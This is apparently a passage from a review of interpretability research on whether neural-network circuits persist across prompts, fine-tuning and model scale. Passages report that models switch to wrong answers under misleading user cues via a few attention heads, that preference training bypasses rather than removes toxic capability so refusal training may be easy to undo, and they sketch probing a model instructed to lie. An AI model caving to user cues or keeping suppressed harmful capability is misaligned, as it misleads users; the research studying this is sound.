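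The model can use the shared addition step and still answer wrongly. When it wrongly answered questions such as "twenty months after October", swapping its activations into addition prompts still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases the error must come after the addition, probably when the model converts the number to a month, a step the researchers did not analyse. They also studied only one model and only questions that count forwards.

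### What decides between the two patterns

The two circuit studies could both be right about their own cases, because they changed different things. Making a word rarer doesn't change the steps of copying, but replacing names with letters changes what the model has to recognise, and asking about the last box changes where it has to look.

Their methods also differ. Rai and colleagues ranked edges with a fast estimate of each edge's effect. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to find circuits the same size as their own, those circuits recovered only 2–15% of model accuracy in models of 160 million parameters or more. Their test required the exact word, which is stricter than a preference between two answers, so the low recovery doesn't discredit the 136-pair study. But a transfer can fail even when the mechanism is the same if the search leaves out edges that the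 model uses on both variants.

Redundancy explains how circuits can differ when the mechanism is the same. Suppose either of two edges can carry the copied word, and a search removes edges one at a time. Removing the first edge changes little, so the search discards it and must then keep the second. On slightly different prompts, it discards the second and keeps the first. The resulting circuits differ even though the network has both edges in each case. Méloux and colleagues had already found many valid circuits for the same behaviour in toy networks. The components of the IOI circuit also change during training, while the procedure stays much the same.

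The 136-pair study also contains evidence of this problem. Pairs that transferred both ways had a median edge overlap of 0.54, and pairs that transferred only one way had 0.55. Even two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58. Nobody could have predicted from the edges alone which circuits would transfer. Shared components are no more reliable a guide, since GPT-2 small used the same 26 heads on sentences where the three-step procedure gives no answer.

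Whether a network uses the same mechanism in two conditions depends on whether parts or states from one do the same work in the other. In the positive control they did not, and transfer collapsed. In Llama, a sum from an addition prompt worked in a question about months. Researchers could run a similar test on names and "Person X" labels, which failed to transfer in all three models. They could copy the state that records "the first name" from a sentence about John and Mary into one about Person X and Person Y, and check whether the model answers with whichever letter came first. If it did, the model would be following the same high-level procedure with partly different components. Researchers could then use its answers on one kind of sentence to predict its answers on the other, but they could not predict what disabling a particular head would do.

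## Does a mechanism survive further training and fine-tuning?

Developers usually keep training a language model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. They fine-tune it on conversations, reward it for correct answers and update it again after release. But most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights), as *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* points out.

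"The mechanism survived" can mean that the same components still compute the result, that the network still follows the same procedure, or that an old alignment map still passes interchange tests without refitting. One of these can be true while another is false, even in the two-unit network that computes "and" after rotating its inputs by 20 degrees. Suppose further training rotates the hidden layer another 90 degrees and adjusts the output weights to match. The same two units still compute "and", but the direction that held the first input now holds the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the old map copies the second input, which is 1 in both, so the network still outputs "false" where the high-level model predicts "true". Rotating the map by 90 degrees as well makes it correct again.

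Suppose training changes only the output threshold, lowering it from 1.8 to 0.5. Both inputs are still in the two units given by the old map, but the network now computes "or".

### Pythia over 300 billion tokens

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the Pythia models through pretraining on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has 154 public checkpoints. The researchers measured behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those from 70 million to 2.8 billion. They used four tasks:

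- indirect object identification (IOI);
- choosing "he" or "she" to refer back to a name such as Paul;
- completing a range of years, such as 1732 to 17__, with a later year;
- choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet".

At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much each edge mattered and kept the fewest top-ranked edges that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

The heads used for these tasks appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output in IOI, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, about when the models learned the task. Performance then stayed mostly steady while individual heads gained and lost roles. In Pythia-160m, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took over. The model's main head for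 continuing a series, such as "11" to "12", also lost its role near the end of training, just as another head became stronger in that role.

To find out whether the procedure changed along with the heads, the researchers split IOI into three steps:

1. Some heads detect that one name occurs twice.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) use this to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the other name to the output, and copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

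They measured each step by path patching, which changes what one head sends to chosen later heads while holding the other heads fixed. The changed signal comes from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink instead of John. If $e_h$ is the resulting shift in the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" when head $h$ sends the changed signal, the score for a step is

$$\frac{\sum_{h \in \text{heads with the right role}} |e_h|}{\sum_{h \in \text{all heads that feed this step}} |e_h|}.$$

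If the heads with the right role account for 3 of a total effect of 4, the score is 75%.

The researchers ran this test on models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They stayed level during training, with no sharp change when heads swapped roles, so the models kept using the same procedure even as different heads carried it out.

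Tigges and colleagues identified the heads afresh at every checkpoint instead of using a fixed alignment map. They kept the heads that passed a test of their role and whose removal hurt performance. In Pythia-160m, a map of the name movers made at 10 billion tokens would have pointed to the wrong head at 100 billion. A score of 50% also means that heads with no known role account for half of a step's effect, so the three steps only partly explain how these models find the name.

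The same steps scored highly in the larger models, although Pythia-160m lacked one type of repetition-detecting head that the others used. Larger models tended to have larger circuits (the correlation ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across tasks), and their circuits generally changed less during training. But the pronoun circuit sometimes changed a lot even late in training.

Tigges and colleagues stress that they chose simple tasks that small models can do, and that harder tasks may allow more ways to reach the answer. All their models share one architecture and training setup. They tracked the procedure in detail only for IOI and did not study fine-tuning.

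A circuit that describes most inputs to a task well early in training may also describe them less well later. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how much of each input's circuit in the language model OLMo-2-1B belonged to a common circuit for the task. This share peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of pretraining and then declined.

### Fine-tuning that strengthens a circuit

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, compared Meta's Llama-7B with three models made by training it further. The task resembled the entity binding task that Rai and colleagues tested, with seven boxes to track. None of the models was fine-tuned on this task, but the two trained on arithmetic did it better than Llama-7B.

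The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama. They then tested the same heads in each fine-tuned model, replacing the output of each remaining head with that head's average output.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of Llama's circuit alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
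| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size got almost nothing right. In Goat and FLoat, the old circuit alone did better than all of Llama, so fine-tuning had improved the heads already in the circuit. New searches in these two models found circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all the heads in Llama's circuit, so fine-tuning had also added components.

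Prakash and colleagues tested the procedure with swaps. Suppose the base asks about the first of three boxes, which hold a document, a pot and a cross. The source has different boxes and objects, and asks about the third box. Copying the output of certain heads from source to base made Llama answer "cross". These heads therefore carry the position of the right object, not its name or the label on its box. The researchers had chosen the heads in Llama, and the same swaps on the same heads had much the same effect in the fine-tuned models. This tests all three claims at once, including the reuse of an old alignment map, but only for whole heads, not for directions within them.

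The researchers also gave Llama and a fine-tuned model the same prompt, then copied the outputs of chosen attention heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models Goat and FLoat. Llama could use these outputs directly, so fine-tuning had preserved how the heads encode the object.

These results cover one task and three descendants of one model, and the researchers did not establish what one of the circuit's four groups of heads does. Llama already did the task far better than chance (14%) before fine-tuning, so it had a working procedure that fine-tuning could preserve.

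### Circuits that change

A model that fails at a task may need a new mechanism. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore chose five kinds of mathematics problem that their models did badly on at first, and tracked the circuits during fine-tuning. Most components stayed in the circuit. Relative to the size of the original circuit, the edges between components changed two to three times as much as the components did. The edges changed most in the middle layers.

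A change in edges is weak evidence that the procedure changed, because Rai and colleagues found that repeated searches can give different edges even in a fixed model. Finding the same components after fine-tuning does not show that a procedure survived, either. The circuits Wang, Hu and colleagues found before fine-tuning reproduced the behaviour of models that mostly gave wrong answers, so there may have been no successful procedure to preserve. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) makes the same point about training a model to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. Nearly all of those edges had ranked highly in the original model, but their weights had changed, so the overlap could not show that the computation was the same.

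Developers sometimes locate the parts of a model that matter for a skill and train only those parts, hoping to leave other skills intact. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a circuit identified before that training helps in choosing the parts. In Mistral-7B, the researchers trained only 800 weight matrices from the arithmetic circuit. This worked no better than training 800 matrices chosen at random with the same mix of attention and feed-forward parts. The model did substantially better when they chose the matrices from the circuit that full fine-tuning would produce.

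This projection failed, since the circuit before training did not indicate which parts would be useful afterwards. The result is weaker evidence about whether the procedure changed, because the best parts to train need not be the parts that carry out the task. The old circuits also did beat random choice when the researchers made them larger. Chen and colleagues also report that circuits shifted during fine-tuning even on tasks the model had already mastered, and that attention changed more than feed-forward parts did. But their measure adds up the changes in every edge's effect, so it would also rise if training only strengthened the same edges.

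The type of training may also affect how much of a mechanism survives. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, kept 52% of the attention heads in the original circuit, compared with 68% for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers.

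These circuits are so large that much of the overlap could be chance. The original circuit has 297 of the model's 576 heads, and the circuit after supervised training has about 265. Picking 265 heads at random would include about 46% of the original circuit, so the observed 52% is only slightly more than chance. After reinforcement learning, the overlap was 68%, compared with 51% expected by chance, which is better evidence that part of the circuit survived. Repeating the search on the original model would show how much of the difference between the circuits comes from the search rather than the training.

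Training can also add new heads to a circuit. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes heads that were part of a model's circuit for reasoning problems after post-training but not before.

### The same heads and different behaviour

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why models give up a right answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue. They tested several kinds, including a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B" and a false earlier answer attributed to the model. In three models, setting eight attention heads to the outputs they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switches to a wrong answer, while doing the same to random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

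These heads were already there after pretraining, and a small amount of unrelated training was enough for one model to use them in chat format. Most of the pretrained models followed cues in plain text, but in chat format they rarely answered correctly in the first place. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with cues. It then followed cues in chat format at least as often as a model that other developers had trained on 939,000 examples. Eight heads that the researchers had found in Meta's chat version accounted for 54% to 73% of the fine-tuned model's switches.

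Reinforcement learning then increased the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out how, Gupta and colleagues ran the checkpoints from before and after this stage, each with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. In two families of models, this moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level. In one family, some random sets of layers did about as well, so the experiment failed a criterion the researchers had set in advance. They traced this to a layer containing an important head, and new random sets without that layer moved the effect by less than 30%. The evidence for these six layers in particular is therefore weaker than the evidence for the broader finding that training adjusts how strongly existing heads respond.

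Cues also affected two models trained from the same pretrained Llama differently. They raised the probability of the wrong option by 15 to 16 percentage points less in Meta's chat version than in Tulu-3-8B, which another group had trained. A researcher who had found the heads in the pretrained model would have known which heads to examine in both, but could not have predicted from them how often cues would lead each model to the wrong option.

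A mechanism can also survive without controlling what the model does. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Lee, Bai and colleagues about direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO reduced toxic output by bypassing the capability to produce it, without removing that capability. Anyone who assumed that the old mechanism still controlled the output would have predicted too much toxic text, but the new behaviour alone could have suggested that the capability was gone. A review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), notes that if fine-tuning makes only shallow edits, training a model to refuse harmful requests may be easy to undo.

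### Using an old map on new weights

Gupta and Gupta came closest to testing a direction within a layer without refitting it. They gave models passages that contradicted facts the models had memorised, and checked whether each answer followed the passage or the memory. Before training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct further, they took its average internal state at layer 21 when it followed the passage and subtracted the average when it followed its memory, which gave a single direction. They then trained nine versions of the model in different ways and used the original direction to steer two of those that had improved. The table compares how often answers followed the passage with this steering and with steering in a random direction.

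| Model and intervention | Random direction | Original direction |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, direction added | 46.0% | 56.9% |
| After DPO, direction subtracted | 70.1% | 42.5% |
| After supervised training on contradictory passages, direction subtracted | 67.2% | 26.7% |

The old direction still controlled the behaviour after both kinds of training. A new search for the important heads after each of six training runs found at least seven of the original top eight. A task that required recalling facts from memory shared none of those eight heads.

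The direction does not account for everything that training changed. Subtracting it from the model with supervised training took that model well below the level of the original, so the intervention disrupted more than the gain from training. Adding it to the original model recovered only 35% of the gain from DPO at a strength that caused no serious side effects. In a Llama model, steering worked at layer 15 but not at layer 21. Steering is also an easier test to pass than an interchange intervention, because it only has to push answers one way.

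When the variable is more precise, there may be no map that could survive further training. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in addition problems at successive stages in the training of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Probes could decode the carry about equally well after supervised fine-tuning and in the final model. Dalton then fitted a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) to each checkpoint separately and swapped the carry between problems. A swap counted as a success only if it changed the intended digit and left the rest of the answer alone. Swaps succeeded in 1.6% of 64 test pairs after supervised fine-tuning and in 12.5% in the final model. The information persisted, but there was no good evidence that either model used it as a carry. The carry may be in a form that this search couldn't isolate,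 or the models may add in some other way.

The table lists which claim each study tested and what it found.

| Study | Same components | Same procedure | Old map without refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Often replaced | Largely the same for IOI | Not tested |
| Prakash and colleagues | Kept, with additions | Same | Worked for whole heads |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Mostly kept, with new edges | Not tested | Not tested |
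| Chen and colleagues | Many replaced, especially in attention | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | Partly kept | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gupta and colleagues | Kept | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gupta and Gupta | Almost all kept | Not tested | Worked for steering in one direction |
| Dalton | Not tested | No clear evidence of a carry | No working map to reuse |

None of these researchers fitted a rotation with DAS at one checkpoint and then ran the same interchange test with it at a later one. A researcher could do this simply by fitting the rotation before fine-tuning, freezing it, and measuring its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) afterwards, alongside that of a newly fitted rotation. If the frozen rotation still passed, that would be better evidence that the mechanism had survived than a pass by the new one, because the frozen rotation was not fitted to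 the new weights. If only the new rotation passed, the mechanism might have survived in a different place, or the search might have found a false match. If both failed, the mechanism might have disappeared or moved somewhere the search could not find it.

Testing a frozen map after every update would also take little compute, since by Asiaee's bound several hundred swaps are enough to estimate its IIA roughly. The test could detect a bypass on the kinds of input it samples, because swapping a variable that no longer controls the answer would leave the answer unchanged.

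## Does a mechanism found in one model hold in larger or separately trained models?

A researcher can try an old alignment map on a fine-tuned model because its components are still in the same places. We can't assume this of a separately trained model, because the order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with all their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. So we have no reason to expect head 1 in layer 3 of one model to match head 1 in layer 3 of another, even if the models share a design and training data. We therefore need to define what would count as the same mechanism.

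Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components of two models can correspond:

- **Function:** they do the same job, wherever they are.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or the same fraction of the way through the network.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relation:** they connect to other components in the same way, as when one type of head always feeds another.
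- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights or activations.

Trott treats function as the minimum. Predicting behaviour also depends on function, while the other four would mostly help a researcher find the component.

To test the scheme, Trott looked at heads that attend to the previous token in four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each model had nine versions with the same design and data but different random seeds. In most versions, such a head appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier and became more specialised. Their position was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and their position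 varied even more between models of different sizes.

The agreement on timing is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly. The study also covers only the heads' development and position. Trott identified them by where they attend and did not test how they affect the output.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's

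The IOI result of Tigges and colleagues is still the best evidence that a procedure recurs across model sizes, but they had to find the heads separately in every Pythia model. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which components would matter in a larger model from those that matter in a smaller one.

They start with a list $s_S$ that gives the importance of each attention head and feed-forward block in the smaller model for some task. A matrix $W$ converts it into a predicted list for the larger model:

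$$\hat{s}_L = s_S W.$$

To learn $W$, they run the larger model on a prompt with the relevant information disrupted. They restore each component's normal activation in proportion to its predicted importance, and adjust $W$ until the output looks normal again. A penalty on the total amount restored keeps $W$ from assigning high importance to every component.

In the strictest test, they learned $W$ on all tasks but one and predicted the circuit for the remaining task. The tasks were IOI, addition, subtraction and three sets of multiple-choice questions. The score is faithfulness averaged over circuits of every size, and an untrained $W$ gets about 0.25.

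| Smaller and larger model | Predicted circuit | Circuit found directly in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2, small to medium | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The first row shows the successful case. Shuffling the smaller model's importance scores before applying $W$ lowers the score from 0.44 to about 0.30, so the prediction does depend on what matters in the smaller model. But it beats the direct search partly because the direct search did badly on the 3B model. Shao and colleagues suspect that circuits are easier to locate in small models. For Qwen, the predictions were barely better than those from an untrained matrix.

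I don't take the failures as evidence that the models work differently, because the method can evidently miss a mechanism that is there. On IOI, a direct search in GPT-2 medium scored 1.42 and the prediction from GPT-2 small scored 0.25, even though Merullo and colleagues had found in 2024 that the two models use the same circuit for this task.

It also predicts only which components are important, not what they compute or what the model will answer. Learning $W$ takes many runs of the larger model, so nobody could use it to predict the important components of a model they haven't trained yet.

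### Twelve combinations of task and model

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture of experts that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. For each task, Xu picked groups of attention heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu did the same with random heads from the same layers.

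The tasks were IOI, completing a range of years, continuing a series such as the days of the week, and recalling where a person lives from prompts like "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". The table shows the group whose removal hurt performance most, with the change in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
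| Years | Heads attending to the start year, −69 | No group mattered much for accuracy | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Series | Heads selected for attending to the latest item, −38 | Heads selected for attending to the latest item, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Who lives where | Heads attending to the city, after a correction, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

The correction in the last row was necessary because the heads Xu first picked in Pythia were lowering accuracy, which rose by 37 points when Xu removed them. Most of them attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, and Xu had to exclude heads of that kind to find a group that supports the task. The same exclusion failed in OLMo because it excluded the heads that mattered for the task.

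Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations share the same main group at a comparable effect size. This conclusion depends heavily on what counts as comparable. In the last row, OLMo and OLMoE both depend most on previous-token heads, with effects of 32 and 38 points. The series results for Pythia and OLMo also involve the same kind of head, but the OLMo result is hard to interpret because removing random heads from the same layer caused an average drop of 58 points.

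I don't think the results show that the three models follow different procedures for IOI. Previous-token heads belong to the early part of the original IOI circuit, so the 82-point loss in Pythia could come from breaking an early step of the three-step procedure. Removing S-inhibition heads also lowered Pythia's accuracy by 33 points. In OLMoE, removing them didn't change accuracy but cut the model's preference for the right name from 3.95 to 0.95. The models differ in which heads do the most damage when removed, but heads that attend to the repeated name matter in all three, as the three-step procedure requires.

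Removing one group of attention heads at a time can also mislead. In Pythia, removing the name movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name.

I'm also cautious about these results because GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of Xu's prompts, compared with 99.3% in the original study by Wang and colleagues, so the set-ups must differ in some way that matters. Xu also had only one training run of each model, so some of the differences between the models could come from the random seed instead of the design or the data. Xu's advice to search for the circuit again in every new model still seems right.

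### Two ways to add around a clock

Separately trained networks do seem to use different algorithms for modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock (10 + 3 = 1). In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers. The networks reached 100% accuracy, but apparently by two methods.

Both kinds of network place the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, $n$ sits at an angle of $30n$ degrees. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers and finds which line through the centre it is on. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line.

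To compute 10 + 3, the Clock algorithm adds the angles 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between 10, at (0.50, −0.87), and 3, at (0, 1), which is (0.25, 0.07). That midpoint is at an angle of 15°, and doubling the angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. For 6 + 7, the midpoint is (−0.93, −0.25), at 195°. It lies on the same line through the centre, on the opposite side, and doubling its angle gives 390°, which is also 30°.

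The algorithms differ in how strongly they favour the answer. For numbers $a$ and $b$ and a candidate answer $c$, the scores are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(30^\circ(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\big(15^\circ(a-b)\big)\big|\,\cos\big(30^\circ(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

| Sum | Clock score, right answer | Clock score, nearest wrong answer | Pizza score, right answer | Pizza score, nearest wrong answer |
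|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the Pizza algorithm can't distinguish the first pair's sum, 8, from the second pair's sum, 10.

With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The trained networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular gaps between the two numbers, as expected from the algorithm. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while a Clock network reduced in the same way stayed at 100%.

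The Clock and Pizza networks gave identical answers until they were damaged, so this is a clear example of a mechanism predicting something that past answers can't. It also shows the risk of assuming that a mechanism found in one model holds in another, since anyone who had studied only the Clock network would have mispredicted the Pizza network's behavior.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied how much a network's attention responded to the input. Networks with more responsive attention tended to learn the Clock algorithm, but wider networks needed more responsive attention to learn it. Widening a network without changing anything else could therefore change which algorithm it learned.

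### Or one way, described twice?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute all this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They re-examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and trained 703 more of each of four designs. They studied all the neurons that share a circle as one group, rather than looking at single neurons. In the signals entering those neurons, the supposed Clock network had the same flat disc of midpoints as the Pizza network. They conclude that both designs use the same algorithm and that the Clock circuit, though possible in theory, doesn't arise naturally.

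*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a description that fits both. The neurons in one of the Pizza network's groups favour answers spaced about 4 apart (59 divided by 15 is 3.93). Other groups have other spacings, and the right answer is the one that all the groups favour. The paper calls this an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

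I find the shared description convincing as far as it goes, but the two released networks are still not interchangeable. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the score for the right answer depends on the gap between the two numbers being added. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means it doesn't depend on the gap at all, they measured 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. Removing circles also affected the two networks differently. Describing them as "the same algorithm" is good enough for predicting answers to ordinary sums, but not for predicting what happens when part of the network stops working.

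### Testing for sameness without knowing the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without having to identify it. Changing a component outside a model's circuit should produce a new network that still follows the same algorithm, so they make such variants of both models. They then check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of another variant of the same model or to those of a variant of the other model. If the two models share an algorithm, they reason, each result should occur about half the time.

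Each round has two comparisons, one starting from each model. If the variant of the same model is closer in $s$ comparisons over $n$ rounds, the score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. The score is 1 if the variant of the same model is closer in 10 of them, 0.7 if it is closer in 13, and 0 if it is closer in all 20.

They first tried this on six transformers they wrote by hand, so they knew which algorithm each one used. Each transformer decides whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four do this by sorting the list and two by counting duplicates. With 100 variants of each, pairs of networks that shared an algorithm scored high. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

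On IOI, the scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that each family has its own consistent circuit.

However, models in a family also share training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar even if they follow different procedures. The hand-written networks don't rule this out, because they weren't trained on text. A better control would be two models from one family that are known to solve a task differently. Middling scores are also hard to interpret. Sun and Toneva got 0.48 when they compared GPT-2 predicting ordinary text with GPT-2 labelling parts of speech, a higher score than the average for two ways of sorting a list.

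Ideally, researchers could interpret a small model, show that a large one is equivalent, and not have to interpret the large one. The test doesn't yet save that work, because Sun and Toneva had to know which components were outside the circuit to make variants for indirect object identification (IOI). They relied on circuits that other researchers had already found in every model.

### When the larger model can do something new

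A larger model may have a procedure that the smaller one lacks. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right option in multiple-choice exam questions. The 1B and 7B versions scored 25% and 26%, about chance, while the 70B version scored 68%. Only the 70B version did better than guessing on made-up questions that needed no facts, so the smaller models' failure wasn't just due to a lack of knowledge.

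The researchers found 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, that accounted for most of the direct effect on the answer. Some of the heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. These heads seemed to select "the Nth item in a list", but that explanation only partly predicted what they did when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters.

In an informal summary, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the standard techniques "basically continued to work" at this size. Their study can't really show whether mechanisms stay the same or differ between models, because the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the task and so had no working mechanism to compare. But Shao and colleagues later cited it as evidence that algorithms persist across scale, and Xu cited it as evidence that the same task uses different heads in different models.

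Nobody could have found the letter-copying heads by studying the 7B model, but its smaller size may not be the reason. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the skill came late because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with about a ninth of Chinchilla's parameters, answered 65% of such questions correctly in experiments by Huang and colleagues.

A larger model's new skill shows up in ordinary testing, but a new procedure for the same task would be harder to notice. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports a possible case in Qwen2.5 models recalling facts such as the capital of France. The most important attention head was in layer 4 in the 0.5B model, but in layer 0, the first layer, in the 1.5B and 7B models. Disabling all the heads in layer 0 reduced accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model.

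Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, but I think there is a more ordinary explanation. The first layer does basic processing of the input, so damage there may ruin almost any task. In Xu's control, for example, removing five random heads from OLMo's first layer lowered the score by 58 points. Venkatesh's paper is also inconsistent about how many heads one must remove to break recall in the smallest model, giving eight in the text and one in the results table.

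A direct test would use a task that a smaller and a larger model both do well, and two high-level models of the task that agree on familiar inputs but disagree on some new ones. Researchers would use interchange interventions to find which high-level model matches the smaller model, use it to predict the larger model's answers to the new inputs, and check those predictions. Neither Venkatesh nor Lieberum and colleagues did this. The modular addition work comes closest, but it used networks with only one or a few layers.

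### How large and how hard

Researchers have tracked a procedure, rather than a list of important components, only for IOI and only across Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They have predicted important components in models as large as Llama-3 8B, including for multiple-choice science questions, but the predicted circuits there were much worse than those found directly. Shao and colleagues note that most circuit research of any kind uses models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Chinchilla is far larger, but researchers studied its mechanism at only one size.

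In all these tasks the model's answer is a word, a letter or a number. The leading models of late 2026 often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, working in thousands of steps. It's not obvious what a high-level model of such a task would look like, but a researcher could pick out a small step, such as keeping track of which file holds which function, and compare how models of different sizes do it. Only the developers could include the strongest models in that comparison, because outsiders can't read or overwrite their activations. Until they do, expecting a mechanism found at 2.8 or 8 billion parameters to hold in those models is what Steel calls simple induction.

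## What has been shown for honesty, misalignment and other traits that matter for safety?

Researchers can write down a correct procedure for indirect object identification (IOI), addition or hierarchical equality before looking inside a network, but there is no procedure for honesty that everyone would accept. An honest model can be wrong, hedge or decline to answer, and a dishonest one can mislead with true statements. It is therefore much harder to check whether an interchange intervention made an answer less honest than whether it produced the answer "John".

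It is also unclear what intervening on honesty would mean. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) points out that a developer could try to make a language model more honest by training it on human feedback, or by constitutional AI, which trains it on written principles. Either could change other traits, so a causal theory has to specify how the intervention may affect them.

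A high-level model is possible in narrow cases. Suppose a researcher tells a language model either to answer truthfully or to lie, then asks it yes-or-no questions. The high-level model has one variable for what the language model believes and another for whether it is lying. Its output is the belief, reversed if the second variable is set to "lying". In the base run, the language model truthfully answers "yes" to "Is Paris in France?" The table gives the predicted answer after a swap from each of two source runs in which the language model is lying.

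| Source question | Answer to source | After copying the belief | After copying "lying" | After copying the answer itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Rome in Italy? | no | yes | no | no |
| Is Rome in Spain? | yes | no | no | yes |

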